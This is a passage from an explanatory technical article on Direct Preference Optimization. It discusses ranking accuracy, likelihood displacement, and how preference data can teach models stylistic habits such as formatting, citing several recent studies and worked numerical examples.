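Chen and colleagues measured how often a trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. Unlike reward accuracy, it ignores the reference policy, so the pair in the worked example is correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy.

They tested models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, the four preference-tuned models scored between 40% and 42%. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, which removes most of the disadvantage of longer responses, raised the scores to 53% or 54%. Two of the four models were trained with DPO, and they scored about the same as the other two.

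Chen and colleagues then followed DPO as it trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's conversations. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order. They explain that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the worked example $c$ is 30, so the loss must fall to 0.049, which takes a margin of 3. By then the pair's weight has dropped to 0.05.

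A policy can rank a pair wrongly even when training has succeeded. If 88% of labellers preferred the chosen response in the worked example, the ideal policy would have a margin of 2 and would have closed only 20 of the 30 units, so it would still rank the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues allow for this by calculating the ranking accuracy of an ideal policy. For the four models on AlpacaFarm, the median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99% without adjusting for length, far above what the models achieved. These figures are somewhat inflated because, where the labellers were unanimous, the calculation replaces 100% with a number just below it. Raising such lopsided odds to the power 1/β can overturn almost any ranking by the reference policy.

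Later work also suggests that low ranking accuracy is less concerning than it looks. Won and colleagues found that preferences in real instruction-following datasets fit the change needed to reach the target policy better than they fit the target policy itself. If so, the labels don't show which response should have the higher raw probability. Chen and colleagues didn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers (the win rate) rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

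### When both responses become less likely

During DPO training, the chosen and rejected responses often both lose probability, as in the second set of values in the worked example. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability has to go to other responses. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

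In experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, training lowered the probability of the preferred answer. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered "Sure" from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. This displacement was benign when the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". The exact token "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings of yes took its place.

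Their explanation is geometric. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by how well the token's vector lines up with it. Suppose these vectors have only one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, which is +1. Moving it by one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities started at 5% for "Never", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Yes", they end at 1%, 53% and 46%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but less likely overall because "Yes" has gained far more.

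Real embeddings have many dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too, but the same effect appears whenever the two responses are similar in the relevant way. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response to get $H_w$ and $H_l$, and define a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores differing between groups. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

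Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. It also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. A step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen responses, which they attribute partly to updates for some responses affecting others. Razin and colleagues' single-prompt results don't contradict this, because they come from full training runs rather than one step.

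Ren and Sutherland describe another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the log-probability of the last one. A step of size 1 lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the scores of the other three by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The step was meant to make only the least likely token less probable, but it did the same to the two middle tokens.

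At the first token where the two responses differ, the upward push on the chosen response cancels this squeezing effect in the simple case. After that token, the responses no longer share the same preceding text, so only the downward push acts on the rest of the rejected response, and its effects can spread elsewhere through the shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this account is simplified. They expect squeezing to be worst when the rejected response was already improbable, as is typical with off-policy data, and suggest it could make a model repeat the same phrases.

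*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in which the rejected response's probability drops sharply, training then does little but lower it further, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset. The paper explains this by differentiating the loss with respect to each response's probability. The derivative for the rejected response is $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ times as large as the one for the chosen response, so it dominates once the rejected response becomes rare.

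That explanation is weaker than it looks, because in the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, both log-probabilities have the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which never exceeds β. The ratio would also imply that in the worked example the push on the rejected response is ten billion times weaker than the push on the chosen one. Yan and colleagues' simulation is better evidence. They trained a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. The effect was fairly mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started out likely, as on-policy responses would.

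*Differential Information* instead argues that displacement depends on the change that the preferences encode. A change spread over many kinds of response smooths out the policy's probabilities, so both responses in a pair can become less likely. Won and colleagues report that instruction-following datasets typically encode such changes. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts another argument, from a later paper by Rafailov and others. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. In the earlier Moon example, it is −0.33. If SFT has made the reference policy imitate the chosen responses closely, their average log-probability should therefore fall. This argument can't fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also observed it in models that had skipped SFT.

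Displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach them to refuse more. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and the dataset ranked refusals above compliance. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33% of the training requests, down from 74%, and Gemma 2B IT refused 55%, down from 81%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusals by less. Replacing DPO with IPO doesn't remove displacement, since IPO's loss also depends only on the margin.

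Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has improved models despite it. So a fall in the chosen responses' probability doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse. The Moon answer could lose probability to a paraphrase with the same facts, or to an equally tidy list that wrongly gives the Earth's shadow as the cause. The margin would be the same in both cases, so only reading what the model writes would tell them apart.

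## Why would this loss learn style when the labels reward content?

Labellers who care only about accuracy can still produce a dataset in which the chosen responses have more bullet points, because the people and models that get facts right often format their answers well too. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) conclude that a policy trained with DPO on such data will usually learn to favour the bullets along with the accuracy, however many pairs it trains on. Their theory covers a much simpler policy than a language model, and it has an exception that matters more than they suggest.

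### A margin made of features

The theory describes each response with a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x, y)$. One feature might count bullet points, and another might be 1 if the answer gives the right cause of the Moon's phases. Causal features, $\phi_c$, determine how good the response is, and the rest, $\phi_s$, are spurious. Moya and colleagues assume that changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed would not change anyone's preference, so the labels reward only content.

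The policy is log-linear, which means that $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$. Training can change the coefficients $\theta$ but not the features themselves. Write $\tilde\theta$ for how far the coefficients have moved from the reference policy's, and $\Delta\phi$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The normalising constants cancel, and the margin becomes

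$$m_\theta = \beta\big(\tilde\theta_c^\top \Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response gives the right cause, the rejected one doesn't, and the chosen one also has three more bullets. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the coefficient for the right cause by 5 and the coefficient for each bullet by 2, the margin is 0.1 × (5 × 1 + 2 × 3) = 1.1, and more than half of it comes from the bullets. DPO on such a policy is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) observes that, in the same set-up, DPO can lower its loss by using any spurious feature that predicts the winner.

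### Mean bias and leakage

Every pair starts with the same weight, so the first gradient step moves the coefficients in proportion to the average feature difference, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$. If the chosen responses have more bullets on average, the bullet coefficient rises on that step. Moya and colleagues call this mean spurious bias.

Later training could undo that rise, so they also work out where the coefficients settle. They assume that margins stay well below 1, where a pair's weight is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. Setting the average gradient to zero then gives

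$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big]$$

For small margins, the DPO loss is roughly $(m_\theta - 2)^2/8$ plus a constant. Training therefore behaves like a least-squares fit with a target margin of 2 for every pair, and the fitted margins fall well short of 2 when the features predict the winner poorly.

With one causal and one spurious feature, the solution for the spurious coefficient is

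$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

Here $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the average squared differences in each feature, and $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the average product of the two differences. The part with $\mu_s$ is the mean bias. Moya and colleagues call the part with $\Sigma_{sc}$ correlation leakage, because the spurious feature gets a coefficient through its relationship with the causal one.

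Leakage can occur with no mean bias. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen response is 3 points better on content and has one more bullet, while in the other half it is 1 point better and has one fewer. The average difference in bullets is zero, but the fit gives content a coefficient of 1/β and bullets a coefficient of −1/β, because this produces a margin of 2 in both halves (3 − 1 and 1 + 1). The policy now penalises bullets, although no labeller objected to them. Because of the minus sign in the formula, leakage lowers the formatting coefficient when better content and more formatting occur together, so it works against the mean bias.

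Theorem 4.1 states that if there is mean bias or leakage, the spurious coefficients are "generically" nonzero. It requires small margins and an invertible $\Sigma$, meaning no feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others. The proof solves the equations above and shows that the mean-bias term can't vanish by itself. The total can be zero only if the leakage cancels that term exactly, or if there is no mean bias and the leakage also vanishes. Both cases have probability zero when $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are picked at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which proposes a method for updating a model's factual knowledge, builds on this result and notes that balancing the average style of the pairs removes the mean bias but not the leakage.

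### When the two channels cancel

In real data, however, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ both depend on how labellers choose, so their values are not random. Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model and reward only the causal features produce exactly the cancellation that the theorem excludes. If $\theta^\dagger$ is the vector of coefficients in their reward, then $\mu$ is approximately $\tfrac12\Sigma\theta^\dagger$ for small reward differences. The solution is then $\tilde\theta^\star = \theta^\dagger/\beta$, whose spurious entries are zero. This agrees with the original derivation of DPO's loss.

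For example, suppose that each pair has one correct answer, which labellers pick 73% of the time and which is the more formatted answer in 80% of pairs. The chosen answer is then the more formatted one in 64% of pairs, and the first gradient step moves the formatting coefficient 60% as far as the content coefficient. But the best formatting coefficient is zero, because formatting adds no information about the winner once the policy accounts for correctness.

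That last condition is demanding, since a language model can't always tell which answer is correct. When it can't, formatting becomes a useful clue. The table extends the example to models that recognise the correct answer in only some of the pairs, with mistakes that are unrelated to formatting. It gives the best coefficients multiplied by β, assuming unlimited data:

| Pairs in which the model recognises the correct answer | Content | Formatting |
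|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The labels are the same in every row and never reward formatting. The policy relies on formatting to the extent that it can't distinguish better content from worse. This seems the most plausible way for content-based labels to produce a preference for style, and it suggests that the problem should be worst on subjects the policy has learned least about.

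In one simulation, Moya and colleagues used Bradley–Terry labels that depended only on the causal features. The spurious coefficients rose early in training, overshot the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute the mismatch to margins that grew past 1. Mean bias could also explain the rise and fall, if it dominates early and later training cancels it.

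Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) state the conclusion more strongly in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the paper. They assume a reward that is linear in the features, imperfect correlations between causal and spurious features, unlimited data and labels that never favour the worse response. Even then, they write, the model puts nonzero weight on spurious features. The assumption about labels rules out Bradley–Terry labellers, who sometimes pick the worse response, so the cancellation above needn't occur. But labels that are never wrong can leave the DPO loss without a minimum, as unanimous labels do, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that training stops while margins are small.

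### Why doesn't more data help?

The coefficients in the table already assume unlimited data, so collecting more pairs from the same source brings a trained policy closer to those values but doesn't change them.

Theorem 5.3 makes this precise for a policy that trains on one distribution of pairs, $P$, and then faces another, $Q$. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average of $\log \sigma(m_\theta)$ on $Q$, let $\theta_Q^\star$ be the best coefficients for $Q$, and let $\theta_{\text{train}}$ be the best for unlimited data from $P$. A policy $\hat\theta$ trained on $n$ pairs satisfies, with high probability,

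$$J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\kappa\,\Gamma_n}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The estimation term shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small regularisation term, so a hundred times as many pairs cut it to about a tenth. The shift term doesn't contain $n$. The proof adds and subtracts $J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})$, then bounds what remains with a Taylor expansion and a standard result on sampling error in logistic regression. The proof requires bounded features and coefficients, small margins, and a loss that doesn't curve much more sharply on $Q$ than on $P$.

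The shift term harms the policy only if the relationship between style and quality changes. If the better answers are still the better formatted ones, a formatting coefficient does no harm and may help. If the relationship disappears, formatting adds noise to how the policy ranks answers. If it reverses, formatting lowers the average margin by as much as it used to raise it. The comparison is with $\theta_Q^\star$, which may well penalise formatting rather than ignore it if plainer answers tend to win on $Q$.

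Moya and colleagues tested the prediction on a small neural network that scores items. Each item had a hidden quality that determined the preferences, ten causal features that tracked quality with noise, and eleven spurious features that also tracked it during training. A fixed random network scrambled all of these together, so the scorer received none of them directly. The researchers trained the scorer on seven datasets of between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, then reversed the relationship between the spurious features and quality. Accuracy on the reversed pairs was about 25% at every size. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network relied on the spurious features heavily enough to score the worse item higher most of the time. Accuracy rose substantially only when they added ties with random labels to the training data.

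The experiment supports the claim about data, but the 25% reflects an unusually reliable shortcut. The noise in each causal feature was as large as the spread of quality. One of the spurious features appears to have been quality multiplied by six, with noise of only 0.15 added. Averaging the ten causal features would leave an error of about 0.32 in the estimate of quality, while dividing the spurious feature by six would leave an error of 0.025. A scorer that ignored this feature would have predicted the training labels less well. In real preference data, bullet points are a far less reliable sign of quality.

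In a linear version of the test, with up to 50,000 pairs, accuracy also plateaued, just below chance. This is harder to explain, because in the published settings the labels depend only on causal features that the model could see, so the spurious coefficients should vanish. The simulation also limited the size of the coefficients, which would leave some reliance on spurious features but probably not enough to bring accuracy below chance.

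### An illustration with 100 pairs

In an invented example, a dataset has 100 pairs, and the chosen response has more formatting in 80 of them and less in 20. Labellers choose on accuracy alone, but they judge a different fact in each pair, such as the cause of the Moon's phases in one and the boiling point of water in another. Formatting is a single feature with a difference of +1 or −1. Each fact has its own feature, with a difference of 1 in its own pair and 0 in the other 99.

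The average difference is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6 for formatting and 1/100 = 0.01 for each fact. The first gradient step therefore moves the formatting coefficient 60 times as far as the coefficient of any one fact. After that step, the 80 pairs with better-formatted chosen responses have positive margins and the other 20 have negative ones, so reward accuracy is 80%, almost entirely because of formatting.

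Training then concentrates on the 20 pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and the fact coefficients begin to catch up. In the least-squares approximation, the policy eventually gives every pair the same margin. For each unit of that margin, formatting contributes 0.59 in the 80 pairs and the fact contributes 0.41. In the other 20, formatting subtracts 0.59 and the fact contributes 1.59. By then, the policy has learned all 100 facts, but on a prompt about any other fact, only the formatting coefficient applies. More pairs of this kind wouldn't help. With 10,000 pairs about 10,000 facts, the first step would favour formatting over any one fact by 6,000 to 1, and the final formatting coefficient would be 0.60.

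The coefficient on a spurious feature doesn't always increase over the course of training, although *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses a gradient argument to claim that it does. As formatting widens the margins of the 80 pairs, those pairs get less weight in the gradient and the other 20 get more, until the upward and downward pushes on the formatting coefficient balance. In the earlier example with Bradley–Terry labels, the coefficient returns to zero.

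The illustration depends on treating every fact as a separate feature. A language model may instead represent correctness as a single feature that many answers share. If a feature for "this answer is true" differs by 1 in all 100 pairs, its average difference is 1, compared with 0.6 for formatting. The first step then moves the correctness coefficient further than the formatting coefficient, and the least-squares fit ends with no weight on formatting. Under the exact loss, β times the formatting coefficient approaches 0.69 while the correctness coefficient grows without limit. Real models are probably somewhere in between, with a general correctness feature that works better on some subjects than on others.

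### Does it learn style as well, first, or instead?

People who say that DPO learns style may mean that it learns style as well as content, learns style first, or learns style instead of content. They often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others, but the theory treats them very differently.

This analysis best supports the claim that DPO learns style as well as content. Spurious coefficients are nonzero for most values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and the table shows how this can happen even when labellers ignore formatting completely. The exception is a policy that can detect everything the labellers reward and is trained on labels that follow Bradley–Terry. Few real policies will meet that standard, although some may come close enough for the effect to be small.

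Whether the model learns style first depends on the data. The theory shows that if there is mean bias, training moves a spurious coefficient from the first step, but it moves causal coefficients in that step too. Formatting leads by 60 to 1 in the illustration with separate facts, but trails when correctness is a shared feature. Units also matter, since counting bullets in tens instead of ones would change how fast the coefficient moves and how much each bullet adds to the margin.

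The theorems don't imply that DPO learns style instead of content. The causal coefficients are normally nonzero too, and they are zero only if style accounts for everything that content would have predicted. The bottom row of the table comes close to this, with 0.13 for content and 0.56 for formatting, and so does the neural network with its nearly perfect shortcut. A policy can also learn content and still behave as if it had learned only style, as the one in the illustration does on a new fact.

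Style can also displace content when the labels themselves reward appearance. The derivation of DPO's loss is enough to explain this case, without Moya and colleagues' theory. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* described a dataset labelled by what looks good to a judge who makes little effort. A model trained on it would put nearly all its weight on looking good, because nothing else would predict the labels as well.

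### From log-linear policies to language models

Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that training could change a language model in ways other than reweighting fixed features, such as by altering what the model believes or how it represents a feature. They still expect the theory to be roughly right for short post-training runs. There is some evidence that models represent many features as directions in their internal vectors, and adjusting the influence of existing features is plausibly the easiest way to reduce the loss.

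There is also a mathematical reason to expect some of the theory to carry over. For small enough changes to its parameters, any smooth network is approximately log-linear, with the gradient of each response's log-probability as that response's features. But these features have one entry for every parameter, perhaps billions in all, and no entry represents bullets or accuracy alone. They therefore can't be split into causal and spurious features, as the theory requires.

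Another limitation is that the formula assumes small margins. Its straight-line approximation to the logistic function is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, but by about 0.12 at a margin of 2, the margin that minimizes the DPO loss when 88% of labellers agree. In Moya and colleagues' linear simulations, the formula underestimated the spurious coefficients when margins were large. They corrected this by multiplying all the coefficients by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

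Experiments with language models point in the same direction, though the cause is less certain. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on responses from a single pair of models with DPO on responses from a larger pool, keeping the prompts and the quality gap the same. The single pair led to higher reward accuracy and wider margins without a matching improvement in the trained model. The theory predicts this result if the policy learns to recognise one writer's habits, but the result doesn't show which habits. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to choose between hotels, and it also lost accuracy when they reversed the spurious correlations. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, made fine-tuned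 models worse.

Both theorems also apply to RLHF reward models whose scores are linear in the features. Such a model's loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$, which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and reference coefficients of zero. The neural network in the data-scaling experiment was closer to a reward model than to a policy, since it only scored items and had no reference policy.

Moya and colleagues also simulated a linear reward model, and its spurious coefficient stayed above zero however many comparisons they added. This result is weaker evidence than the theorems because the spurious feature changed whenever one of the causal features did, and by the same amount, so no amount of data could have separated the two. The theory gives no reason to expect DPO to learn more style than a reward model would from the same labels, but it leaves out the differences that Shi and colleagues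 found between policies and reward models.

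## Where do the stylistic differences in preference data come from?

The theory in the previous section assumes a dataset in which formatting already predicts which response won. That pattern can come from the labellers' tastes or from how the models tend to write their responses.

### What judges reward

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of paying people to compare responses. These judges can favour longer responses more than people do, as GPT-4 did in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* doesn't measure such biases itself, but it cites later studies in which length, formatting and the judge's similarity to the model that wrote the response affected the judge's choices.

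Judge-labelled datasets can still be fairly balanced in length. GPT-4o scored responses from many models to create the preference data for Tülu 3. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen responses in that data averaged 444 tokens and the rejected ones 441. In a similar dataset for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. Neither figure isolates the judge's preference for length, because weak models sometimes ramble, and their long, bad answers could mask a preference for long, good ones.

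Relabelling the same responses is more informative. Geng and colleagues took pairs in which the chosen response always came from the larger of two models and asked GPT-4o to relabel them. It agreed with 80.5% of the original labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those of the model trained on the original labels. Geng and colleagues attribute this to judges' known bias towards length, which is plausible, but GPT-4o may also have chosen some longer answers for their extra detail. The model trained on its labels did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions (62% against 58%), and slightly worse on a set of competition mathematics problems.

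Another way to isolate the labeller's effect is to have one model write both responses, so that its habits affect both equally. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. After DPO on these pairs, the model's answers grew only from 1,502 to 1,530 characters. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with a baseline model's, rose from 13% to 22%. So this reward model hardly favoured longer answers, though another might.

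They also asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in a sample of pairs. About 36% of the differences it named were in features they considered irrelevant, such as tone and humour, compared with 38% when two different models wrote the responses. Using one model to write both responses therefore reduces the share of irrelevant differences only slightly, but it means the label can't be inferred from which model wrote each response.

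### Delta learning

Developers can also skip the judge and label a stronger model's response as chosen, as Ettinger and colleagues did for much of Olmo 3's preference data. The rationale is Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. Training the model to imitate the chosen response would then be useless or harmful, but training it to prefer that response to a worse one could still help.

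They first demonstrated this with a purely stylistic goal, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. The table shows what happened when they trained it on responses with two or three headings:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
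| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the responses it was trained on. The two responses in each preference pair consistently differed by only one heading, but DPO pushed the model in the direction of that difference, far past anything in the data, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading.

The same approach also improved general ability. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct (chosen) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct (rejected). Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the model that wrote the chosen responses averaged only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judging, gave an average of 63.0. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 76% to 83%, which would be unlikely if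 the model had learned only to format its answers.

Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse.

A larger model's habits are not always better, however. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak, or trick into unsafe answers, than the 1.5B model. Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90% to 75% after it was trained on that pair. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because the larger model was the less safe of the two. The prompts may also have contributed, since training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered resistance to 79%.

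Their theory explains when weak teachers can help. In a logistic regression with the correct parameters $\theta^*$, let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher with $\theta^*$. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' parameters, and at first this helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle u_0, u_\Delta \rangle$$

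Here $u_0$ is the student's error, meaning the part of its normalised parameters at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $u_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers' parameters. In many dimensions, two random errors are almost at right angles, so the right-hand side is close to zero. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of random teacher pairs improve the student in more than 2,000 dimensions.

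The improvement is small and depends on stopping training in time. For typical teachers in that example, the formulas imply that the student peaks at about 80.2%, then falls to about 57% if training never stops, because the teachers' errors keep accumulating. The theorem uses a simpler loss than DPO's, without a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. But it shows how a pair of models could provide a useful signal while their other differences harm the student.

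### How well does one habit predict the label?

The reply in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* is that the differences between two particular models are systematic. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullets in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses them in a share $p_r$. Somebody who sees only the bullets could guess that the bulleted response is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both responses have bullets or neither does. If the models write independently, the accuracy of this guess is

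$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$$

If the rejected responses have more bullets, guessing the plainer response works better, so in general the accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$.

If 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have bullets, independently of each other, then guessing that the response with bullets was chosen, and tossing a coin when both or neither have them, is right in 80% of pairs. Only the chosen response has bullets in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs, and the guess is right in all of them. Both or neither have bullets in 34%, and the coin toss is right in half of those, which adds 17%. In the remaining 3%, only the rejected response has bullets and the guess is wrong.

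The formula holds even without the paper's assumption of independence. The accuracy is always one half plus half the difference between the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has bullets and the share in which only the rejected one does. That difference equals $p_c - p_r$ even if some prompts lead both models to use bullets. The accuracy also stays at 80% no matter how many pairs the two models write.

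When the writers come from a larger pool, the relevant gap is the average of $p_c - p_r$ over the pairs. Suppose half the pairs come from the two models above, and in the other half the chosen model uses bullets 40% of the time and the rejected model uses them 80% of the time. The gaps are 0.6 and −0.4, which average to 0.1, so bullets predict the label with only 55% accuracy.

Pooling works only when the models' habits vary within each kind of prompt. If the first two models wrote all the maths answers and the other two all the code, a policy could learn to prefer bullets in maths and avoid them in code. It would be right in 80% of maths pairs and 70% of code pairs, even though the full dataset looks almost balanced. Pooling also fails if stronger models generally use more bullets than weaker ones, because new pairs then add to the same difference, and it can't correct for a judge who likes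 bullets.

### Do single pairs make worse models?

The researchers tested this by taking the prompts of the OLMo 2 1B dataset, whose responses came from many models with a judge's labels, and replacing the responses with those of a single pair of models. They labelled the larger model's response as chosen and trained several small models with a length-normalised version of DPO. The last column averages the benchmark changes for the four models that they trained on every dataset in the table:

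| Source of the responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55% | 64 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | 1.0 |

Every pair did much worse than the original data. Length alone doesn't explain this. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, and the Gemma pair, which had the largest difference, did better than either Qwen3 pair.

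The researchers also measured eleven formatting features in answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, bullets and boxed results. A simple classifier used these features to separate chosen from rejected responses. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers picked the second pair to show how extreme the problem can get, and both results come from one type of maths problem.

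A marker that the task requires can still separate the two responses in a preference pair. If a prompt asks for the answer after a particular marker and only the larger model complies, the marker separates the responses because one of them followed the instruction. So the argument that a required marker would appear in both responses, and therefore couldn't separate them, isn't quite right.

As mentioned in the previous section, reward accuracy was higher with single pairs. The gap was about 27%, and the researchers infer from it that the policy was exploiting the writers' habits. They assume the quality gap is the same in both datasets, but they had replaced every response, and a 32B model may beat a 0.6B model by more than one pooled response beats another. A judge's labels are also noisier than those from a fixed rule, which would lower reward accuracy whatever the policy learned.

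Huang and Goyal's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the labelling rule because they changed the labels but kept the responses the same. For each prompt, Gemma 2 9B wrote one response and Mistral 7B wrote the other. A fixed rule always labelled Gemma's response as preferred, while a reward model scored it higher about 70% of the time. If Gemma used bullets in 90% of its responses and Mistral in 30%, bullets would predict the fixed rule's labels with 80% accuracy. They would predict the reward model's labels with only 62% accuracy if bullets didn't affect the reward model's scores.

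After DPO on the reward model's labels, Llama 2 7B Chat's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.4% to 11.5%. With the fixed labels it fell to 9.0%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23% to 19%. Huang and Goyal counted five emoji tokens among the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training on the fixed labels. Most of the others were the asterisks used for bold text and bullets. One of the emoji tokens they name is Llama 2's code for a line break, so layout probably accounts for more of the change than they suggest. That token and the asterisks were much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. But the fixed rule also favors the worse content whenever Mistral's answer is better, so style can't be the only cause of the lower scores.

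### Does a larger pool help?

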